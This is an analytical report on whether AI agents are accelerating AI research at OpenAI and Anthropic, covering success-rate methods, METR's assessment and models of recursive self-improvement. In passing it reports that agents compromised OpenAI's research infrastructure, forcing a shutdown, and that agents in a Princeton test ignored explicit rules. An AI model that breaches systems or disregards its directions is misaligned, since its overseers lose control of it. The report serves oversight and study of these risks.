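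Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. These claims are hard to interpret, because a company may blame AI when the real cause is falling sales, or may cut jobs because it expects agents to do the work later. The count also misses companies that quietly stop hiring. It shows that managers are acting on their beliefs about AI, but not that agents are doing the work of the people who left.

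OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, found that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours. OpenAI sells AI tools, and larger budgets don't mean that clients got more for their money. In September, PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index* reported that clients had asked 36.6% of digital freelancers to fix or finish work produced by AI, and 28.7% to lower their rates because AI could do the job more cheaply. Even so, 45% had more work than a year earlier, and 15% had less.

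## OpenAI's goal of an automated research intern by September 2026

On a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected to have systems working at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems doing more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. OpenAI meant the intern as a step towards AI that can improve itself with little human help.

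Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, described the larger project as the company's "North Star" for the next few years. Pachocki told Heaven he pictured "a whole research lab in a data center".

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". No outside body checked this beforehand, so the claim depends on how OpenAI defined an intern and what it measured.

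### What counts as an intern

The description of the intern changed between the livestream and the announcement.

| Date | Description |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Does AI research at the level of a research intern |
| March 2026 | An "autonomous" intern that handles tasks a person would need a few days for |
| September 2026 | Does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days |

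By September, the description had changed from "autonomous" to "under human direction", and the tasks had to be well defined. Both changes make the goal easier to reach, but they also fit an internship, since a supervisor usually chooses an intern's project and checks on it. The bigger problem is that none of the three descriptions gives a success rate, so a system could be said to do three-day tasks whether it finishes one in ten or nine in ten.

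Under the September definition, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. They also turn vague questions into well-defined tasks, which can be much of the difficulty in research.

People at OpenAI had used their power to pause work that summer. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that runs its training jobs, then restored it with tighter restrictions. In August it added security rules for its Astra models. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on those models fell by a further 59.2%, but researchers offset about 85% of the drop by moving computing power to other models. Restricting one model may therefore redirect research more than it slows it.

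Some OpenAI staff thought the company had an automated research intern before September. In July, the researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. That is one senior researcher's preference, and a model that answers in minutes can be the better choice for many small jobs even if it cannot finish a three-day project.

### How OpenAI measured success

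OpenAI's September post, *Research acceleration*, estimated how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Replying to readers, OpenAI staff said they had drawn a random 2% of conversations from 1 January to 31 July. An "agentic classifier", itself an AI agent, then looked for evidence of how each task had turned out. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed.

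This method has an advantage over METR's because it uses real tasks that researchers wanted done, with the unclear requests and half-documented code of ordinary work. It is much less exact, though, because nobody timed a person doing the same tasks. If the estimates are too high, so that a task listed at four hours would take a person two, the agents look better at long tasks than they are.

OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. If 30 of 100 tasks were uncertain and the agent succeeded on 35 of the other 70, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. OpenAI also left out chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. With 50 sessions, chance alone can move a 50% rate by about 14 points either way, so small month-to-month changes mean little.

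The AI judge is another source of error. On the Remote Labor Index, the judge that the Center for AI Safety tried accepted nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as people did. OpenAI's classifier can assess work more easily when it can check that a program ran or a training run finished than when the product is an analysis that somebody has to read.

OpenAI found that success rates generally rose from January to July, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Those successes are compatible with "under human direction", though they are only weak evidence of what the agents could have finished alone.

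### The rates in October

OpenAI published a second report on 18 November, with a revised method and a longer data series. It estimated that between March and October, the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. The
proportional increase was larger for the longer tasks. Even those take a person no more than one working day, while the definition of the intern includes tasks that take a few days.

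The rate also varied widely by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
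| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

An agent monitoring a training run reads a steady stream of numbers and checks for a short list of possible problems. Code that serves a model to millions of users has to be correct, fast and compatible with a large existing system. OpenAI calls this uneven performance across tasks a "jagged frontier". A research manager can use the difference to decide what to delegate, since 79% may be good enough to let an agent monitor runs overnight, while at 25% most of the work on serving code would return to staff.

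### Why delegation muddies the trend

OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers give agents. To see how large this effect could be, suppose researchers give agents only monitoring and inference code tasks, and the agents succeed on 79% of the monitoring tasks and 25% of the inference code tasks, as they did in October.

| Share of tasks that are monitoring | Overall success rate |
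|---|---|
| 10% | 30% |
| 25% | 39% |
| 40% | 47% |

The overall success rate rises by 17 points even though the agent is the same in every row. OpenAI's data make a shift of this kind plausible. In September, the company used a list from Epoch AI to sort its coding agents' text by kind of work. Every category had grown since January, but growth was especially strong in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in November's breakdown.

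The bias can also make agents seem to improve less than they have. Researchers trust better agents with harder tasks, and OpenAI reported that they were delegating more high-level and longer ones. A stronger agent could therefore show a flat success rate. Grouping tasks by length removes some of this effect, but a four-hour task can be routine or nearly impossible.

OpenAI could separate the two effects by keeping the mix of tasks fixed when it averages the rates, or by giving each new model the same set of old requests. Without either check, a doubling from 23% to 46% is good evidence that agents finish more of what researchers ask, but weaker evidence that they have become twice as good at research.

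### Spending and use

Agent use inside OpenAI has grown faster than the success rates. The table shows what a researcher's daily use would have cost at OpenAI's customer prices. The September figure for the heaviest users is calculated from the 105% rise OpenAI reported for October.

| | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | about $11,200 | $23,000 |

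Higher prices may explain part of the increase. GPT-6 Astra came out in September at about twice the rates of GPT-5.6 Sol, so a researcher who switched to it and did the same amount of work would have spent about twice as much. Price doesn't affect the measure of how long agents run. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reported 5.7 agent-workdays (eight hours of one agent running) per researcher per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. Two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once during their busiest periods.

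An hour of agent time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's time, and several agents may be trying the same thing. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company notes that its computing power had also grown a lot. It expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time, which is what Demirer and colleagues found among programmers on GitHub.

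The most convincing sign that OpenAI's agents are useful in everyday work is that researchers ask colleagues for help less often, which they wouldn't do if the agents' answers were useless. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts also fell in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had picked up the questions.

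In November, OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer together with a 2024 model. The choices were hypothetical, and the respondents build these systems. Their answers are still consistent with the heavy use of agents, but they measure how much agents help skilled people rather than whether agents can work like an intern.

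### Where the main ideas came from

For its November report, OpenAI asked researchers to say who had come up with the central ideas behind its two latest flagship models. Those who worked on pretraining credited people with all the central ideas in GPT-6 Astra and said that models had helped implement them.

Their answers differed for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the same day as the report. Pretraining researchers described working out ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in post-training (the later stages of training, which shape how a model behaves) and in safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named.

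The evidence for the change is a few people's recollections from one part of the company. It is hard to divide credit for an idea that takes shape in a conversation, and people may overrate their own share or, if they are enthusiastic about the tool, the tool's. OpenAI should have records of many of these conversations, so it could check the accounts against them. Outsiders could not do this in the dispute over Claude and the Copenhagen group's enzymes.

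Staff told OpenAI that agents lack "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, and that some of their output is slop that needs close review before anyone builds on it. Infobae reported that one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead over agents in ideas for long.

OpenAI separately assesses this ability under its safety framework, and determined that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released to reach the High level for AI self-improvement. The blogger thezvi lists the five tests behind that decision in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In one, the model has to work out from code and logs why a real OpenAI experiment failed. In two others, it has to shorten the time needed to train a small language model and improve an already trained model within a fixed budget.

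All five have a definite answer or score, so they measure the kind of well-defined work described in the intern's definition. thezvi thinks they don't give a great picture by themselves but are good enough when combined with experience using the model. OpenAI declared the intern goal met ten weeks earlier, when none of its released models had reached High.

### Naam's 16 minutes

OpenAI's rates also allow a comparison with METR's time horizons. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* calculates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI from these rates, and one of nine minutes at Google from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with Gemini 4 Argon.

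He says that correcting OpenAI's figure upward to account for faulty requests and tools doesn't change his main conclusions. But the correction means the 16 minutes is already a generous estimate, and it may explain part of the gap between the two companies.

For the comparison, Naam used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, a rise of about five points on the index went with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. Extending that pattern to newer models gives a horizon of roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as its real one, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times as long as its real one.

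A rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates gives a similar answer. It uses lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups of tasks, the midpoints of their ranges on METR's doubling scale, and fits METR's logistic curve through the two points.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Predicted success on a 24-hour task | 3% | 17% |

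The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because his figure includes an upward correction and this one doesn't. Two points also can't determine a curve so far outside the range they cover. The calculation does help explain his claim that the real-world horizon is falling further behind. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, a little slower than METR's 3.6 months, but the 80% horizon hardly moved, because most of the improvement was on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve.

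Part of that flatness may come from misunderstood requests or missing permissions. Naam's correction is meant to remove such cases, but people who delegate work to agents still encounter them. His analysis is therefore more useful for judging how much an agent can do unsupervised than for judging how hard a problem it can solve at its best.

Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, had said that benchmark times and real times might differ significantly. A constant gap would only delay the scenario's forecasts, so his case against them depends on the gap continuing to grow. The delegation problem affects all of OpenAI's data on whether it does.

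### A test with unpublished papers

All the evidence on the intern so far comes from OpenAI. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by Peter Kirgis, Andrew Schwartz, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, with co-authors from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports an independent test of whether agents can do AI research. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Agents then had six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use, to answer the same questions and write a paper. The agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online.

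The original authors reviewed the results and rejected both papers. Kirgis and colleagues then spent more than 100 hours reading the agents' logs to find out why.

The agents proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but dropped them quickly after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day and never changed course afterwards. Their own automated reviews raised many of the objections that the experts later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Both agents finished with hours to spare and more than half of the model budget unspent, although their instructions had encouraged them to use it.

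The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Two papers are also a very small sample. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues' paper on the test, reports that the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and that a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended much the same way. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and several abilities improved sharply between July and November.

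An intern would rarely be given an open question and six days to work on it alone, so a rejection here is mainly evidence that the automated researcher planned for 2028 does not already exist. The agents also ignored explicit, easy rules about how long to explore, how often to ask for a review and how long the paper could be. This matters for the intern because a system that works "under human direction" has to follow directions.

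### Whether OpenAI met the goal

OpenAI probably met the goal under its own definition. By September, agents were carrying out well-defined research tasks for most of its researchers, under human direction. The evidence is weakest for tasks that take a few days, because OpenAI reported success rates only for tasks of up to eight hours. In the spring, METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days, for Claude Mythos Preview, also on well-defined tasks. It is hard to believe that OpenAI's agents could never finish a task of a few days, and the definition requires only that they sometimes can.

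A stricter definition would follow the October 2025 wording and require work at the level of an intern. A research group should then be able to hand over an intern's usual mix of tasks, including some that take several days, and get usable results most of the time without stepping in. The agents did not meet that standard in September or October. They finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own, and would presumably have done worse on longer ones. They failed at least 70% of the time on two of the kinds of work in OpenAI's breakdown.

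Human interns also fail at some tasks, and in METR's timed trials even skilled people succeeded on only about half of their attempts at the longer tasks. If OpenAI gave the same requests to a group of interns and they finished 35% of them, the stricter goal would look much closer. That comparison would do more to settle the argument than further months of agent data.

OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an automated researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision. Such a system would have to take over much of the choosing and designing that people still do, but in August high-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Pachocki, who had set the 2028 date, published his own post at the same time as the September announcement, calling on AI companies to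 slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

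## Anthropic's threshold for AI research going twice as fast

OpenAI's intern goal was about which research tasks agents can do. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, instead sets a threshold at a doubling in the pace at which its models improve, with AI as a plausible cause. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had not reached that pace. On 10 November it told prospective investors that it had met the threshold.

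In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, from 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez explains why the pace matters for safety. If AI does much of the work of building the next model, that model arrives sooner and does even more of the work on its successor. Each round leaves people less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build another.

### What the threshold requires

The current policy took effect in July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold, one of which is a single model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November, does not seem close to that.

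The other way concerns the pace of improvement from one model to the next, and the whole dispute is about this one. It has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects a year's progress to equal two years' progress at the baseline rate.
- Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

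Anthropic compares its current pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Doubling its speed after an unusually slow year would therefore not meet the threshold.

Other parts of the wording make the threshold easier to reach. AI doesn't have to cause the whole doubling, so Anthropic could still meet the condition if hiring had raised the pace to 1.3 times the baseline and AI had raised it the rest of the way to 2. A well-founded expectation of a doubling is also enough, so Anthropic doesn't have to measure one first.

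Anthropic notes in the policy that doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling each researcher's output. A researcher who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish, and much of a model's improvement comes from training it with more computing power.

### How a capability index is built

To tell whether progress has doubled in speed, Anthropic needs a scale that covers several years of models, and no single benchmark can do that. Anthropic bases its scale on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined benchmark score that Naam compared with OpenAI's task data.

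Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

The parameter a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Software searches for the values of C, D and a that best match all the known scores. METR uses the same S-shaped curve for time horizons, but it gets a task's difficulty by timing people, while Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from which models do well on it. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests, as long as a chain of shared benchmarks connects GPT-4 to the models of 2026.

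Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a is 0.15. The formula then gives these scores:

| Model's capability | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 135 | 10% |
| 150 | 50% |
| 165 | 90% |
| 180 | 99% |

The last 15-point step on the index adds only nine percentage points to the score. An index can therefore keep rising after individual benchmarks level off, as long as somebody keeps adding harder ones.

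Naam equates about five points on the index with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Epoch puts the recent trend of the best available models at 14 to 15 points a year, and the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out at about 16. At that rate, the horizon doubles roughly three times a year, or once every four months. At twice the speed, it would double every two months.

Epoch also found that the best score on the public index has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, so the pace has already nearly doubled once. The speedup began when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and agents in 2024 were too weak to have contributed much to it.

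Anthropic calculates its own version of ECI, called AECI. Most importantly, unlike ECI, AECI includes models Anthropic has never released, so it can show progress months before the public sees it. Outsiders can't reproduce those models' scores. A point on AECI also may not be the same size as a point on ECI.

### Anthropic's estimates before METR's report

METR had doubted Anthropic's assessments since the spring. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) said the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of its models, but METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the framing and answer options were poor, and earlier METR research, such as its 2025 trial with programmers, had shown that people estimate such things badly.

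Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August, covered February to July. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before, and its best task-based tests had saturated, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported.

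The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR later calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have told readers more than "less than 2".

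Anthropic also gave estimates in its autumn system cards, the documents a developer publishes with a new model. thezvi cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 and of about 1.7 times from the October card for a Haiku model, Anthropic's smallest type. The August report relied on leading indicators, such as signs of how quickly research is going, while benchmark scores reflect an improvement only after somebody has trained a model with it, so the lower figures do not mean that progress had slowed since August.

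### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and received much of the data they asked for, including:

- benchmark scores and AECI values for unreleased models
- records of how algorithms and training methods had improved
- the computing power that went into training, by area
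- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- surveys of how much faster staff thought AI made them
- forecasts of how a future model would score

In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

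METR agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information in exchange for access. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages and published a shorter version on 5 November. METR's staff say in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that they were free to share their highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence they found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than it would like.

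Much of the evidence was also ambiguous, and the METR team disagreed about how to interpret it. The main conclusion is therefore the view of most of the project's staff.

### What METR concluded

METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers tasks with clear instructions and a clear standard of success. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

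The main evidence that METR could publish is the AECI trend. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The new rate is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before. The estimate includes three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

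| How METR made the estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| Other choices of data and method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement for well-specified tasks | about 2 (1.3–3) |

The confidence interval covers only chance variation under one way of fitting the line. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is wider because it reflects different reasonable choices by the analyst. A factor of 1.1 would mean that hardly anything has changed since 2025, so the AECI trend alone cannot settle whether Anthropic reached a factor of 2.

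METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more of it every year, but that growth did not speed up, so it can't explain why the scores began rising faster. The finding doesn't cover the computing power researchers use to try out ideas before a training run, and a larger supply of that would also speed up progress.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but thinks other causes probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. As Rodriguez puts it, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Most of METR's reasons for this are in the material that Anthropic removed.

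These figures allow a rough estimate of AI's own contribution. If the pace is 1.9 times the baseline, the extra progress is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the baseline. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and it led them to bring their forecasts forward.

*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reproduces in German METR's reasons why its own estimate could be too low or too high. METR may have underestimated the acceleration if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if AECI understates how much more useful the models have become. It may have overestimated the acceleration by giving too little weight to causes other than AI, or to the fact that AECI consists of tasks with checkable answers. At OpenAI, progress on such tasks has been faster than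 on everyday work, and Naam points out that Anthropic has not released comparable data on its own staff's tasks.

Finally, METR cautions that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

### Whether Anthropic was catching up

The strongest public argument against METR's explanation starts from that slow period. In November, nostalgebraist looked at each company's ECI scores separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did not begin to rise faster until late 2025, when their rate also increased by a factor of about two.

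On this view, each company had a single speed-up and Anthropic's came about a year later. The likely cause would be large-scale reinforcement learning, the kind that produced o1 and DeepSeek-R1, rather than help from Claude. If AI assistance had added a second doubling to the one from reasoning models, one might expect the industry's combined pace to have doubled twice, but it has not.

METR's figure for all developers fits this account fairly well. When METR included other companies' models, the acceleration since October 2025 fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR gives two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean some of the later rise isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do, which would make its own trend the better guide.

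The argument also weakens the claim that, because the acceleration has lasted, AI must be causing it. OpenAI's faster pace after 2024 lasted too, even though agents could do little research then. A new training method can evidently keep producing gains for a year or more as developers scale it up.

But METR, unlike nostalgebraist, saw internal records of how reinforcement learning, pretraining and data had improved at Anthropic. METR also considered whether Anthropic's early progress had been unusually slow, and still credited AI with most of today's acceleration. An outsider who finds the catching-up explanation more natural cannot check whether the records rule it out.

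A single large step could also look like a steeper trend. Anthropic's Mythos models are a size above its Opus models. If a company normally gains 15 points a year and a bigger model adds 7 points once, the company gains 22 points that year, about 1.5 times the usual number, and then returns to 15. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, matched the points quite well. METR argues that the jump alone is not enough. Its evidence is mainly the unreleased models, because the scores of public models would also fit a single step followed by the old rate of progress, as thezvi concedes.

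### How much faster researchers would have to work

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has read only the public version of the report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, since capabilities are improving about twice as fast and AI is plausibly the main reason. She then works out how much AI must be helping each researcher for that to be true.

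AI models improve for two reasons. Developers train them with more computing power, and researchers find better algorithms, which get more out of the same computing power. AI assistance speeds up only the research. If better algorithms normally account for half of all progress, they have to arrive three times as fast to double the total:

0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

If they normally account for two-thirds, they have to arrive 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for the uncertainty in METR's estimates.

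Finding better algorithms in turn takes both people's work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally:

rate of discovery = √(labour × computing for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much, so her range is 4 to 9. She raises her estimate to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and each new improvement takes more work than the last. She means that it is as if every researcher could think, read and type ten times as fast, not as if each had nine assistants.

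In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported about half that.

The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cotra's figure is very sensitive to the assumption about experiments. The table shows how much more labour it would take to double or triple the rate of discovery, depending on how much labour matters relative to computing power.

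| Weight of labour | Labour needed for 2 times the rate | Labour needed for 3 times the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |
| One-half (Cotra's assumption) | 4 times | 9 times |
| One-third | 8 times | 27 times |

The staff figures have the weakness that METR criticized in Anthropic's February survey. People are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without AI, and METR itself calls these reports hard to interpret. Cotra says the labour estimate could be substantially too high or too low.

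Her argument does show how surprising the claim is. AI has to multiply the work of Anthropic's researchers several-fold before it can double the pace of progress, and few people expected that so soon. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher whom Cotra thanks for help with her modelling, had predicted that progress would speed up only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anyone who expected that should want more than a noisy trend line, so it matters that Anthropic has kept the rest of METR's evidence private.

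### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts the company's value at about $1.02 trillion at the top of the price range. US companies that sell shares to the public have to describe their risks in a filing with the regulator, and Anthropic revised the filing's passage on the threshold twice in about two weeks.

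| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" |

In the last version, Anthropic explained that it had based this conclusion on what it expects of future models and its overall rate of progress. It had not observed the required acceleration in its current models. It also removed its earlier statement that no current model exceeded the threshold. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company said it did not believe the model had met the threshold, but was uncertain.

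Zinner points out that the two documents are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading. The policy sensibly lets Anthropic decide based on what it expects, because a benchmark score shows how productive its research was some months earlier, when it was developing the model. If Anthropic waited until the trend was unmistakable, it would apply its safeguards after the research they are meant to cover.

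A decision based on a forecast is much harder to check, though. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR lists the forecasts for future models among the evidence it was not allowed to share.

A false statement in a share offering can have legal consequences, so a company has a reason to be careful and to disclose a risk early. But investors may also like to hear that an AI company's progress is speeding up, so the setting of the announcement doesn't settle how much to trust it. METR's independent estimate of close to 2 carries more weight because METR had nothing to sell.

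METR's separate review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was also published on 5 November. It agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but calls it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations lean towards thinking it had not. METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, published by KSL.

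Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied to METR the same day. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that the material is commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster, which would increase the danger METR is worried about.

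That defence is reasonable for details of training methods but weaker for a forecast of when Anthropic expects to reach a given pace, because a competitor would learn little from it about how to match that pace.

McCandlish promised a report within weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of how fast its research is going and where it stands against the policy. The Mythos 5.2 system card also said more would follow on the trends in acceleration. As of 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

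### When faster research feeds on itself

The threshold also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to greater acceleration. That depends on whether the additional research done by better models outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding each improvement.

In a simple model of how these effects combine, each doubling of an AI's capability takes twice as much research as the one before, and the first takes six months. How long the later doublings take depends on how much more research the AI can do after each one.

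| Research done per month after each doubling | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as much | 6 months | 4 months | 2.7 months | 1.8 months |
| 2 times as much | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 6 months | 8 months | 10.7 months | 14.2 months |

In the top row, the speed-up leads to further speed-ups because the AI's output grows faster than the difficulty of the work. In the bottom row, the speed-up fades because the work gets harder faster than the AI gets better, even though AI still does a great deal of useful research and could do all of it.

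The top row can't continue for long, because it would fit any number of doublings into 18 months, which is impossible. Something else would run short first, most likely computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, then tripling labour with the same computing power raises the rate of research by only √3, or 1.73 times, which is less than the 2 times needed to keep up the pace. The second doubling would then take 6.9 months instead of four, and the third would take eight. Progress would therefore fade instead of running away as it does in the table. To prevent that, computing power for experiments would have to grow by at least a third during each doubling.

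METR looked for such limits and saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, training compute, experiment compute or data would hold Anthropic back significantly in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this conclusion because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. As long as people have to direct the work, their time can limit its pace even when there is enough computing power.

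Programmers on GitHub wrote much more code but did not publish many more releases, because the remaining human work limited how much they could release. If METR is right that AI has raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times the baseline, human work limits Anthropic's research much less than it limited those programmers.

The AECI scores could eventually show which row of the table is closest to the truth. A speed-up that feeds on itself should make the line of scores over time curve upwards, while a single improvement in training methods should make it steeper but leave it straight. Anthropic's public scores since late 2025 look roughly straight to nostalgebraist, but METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further. With one year of data and only a few models, either could be right.

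### What Anthropic has done since

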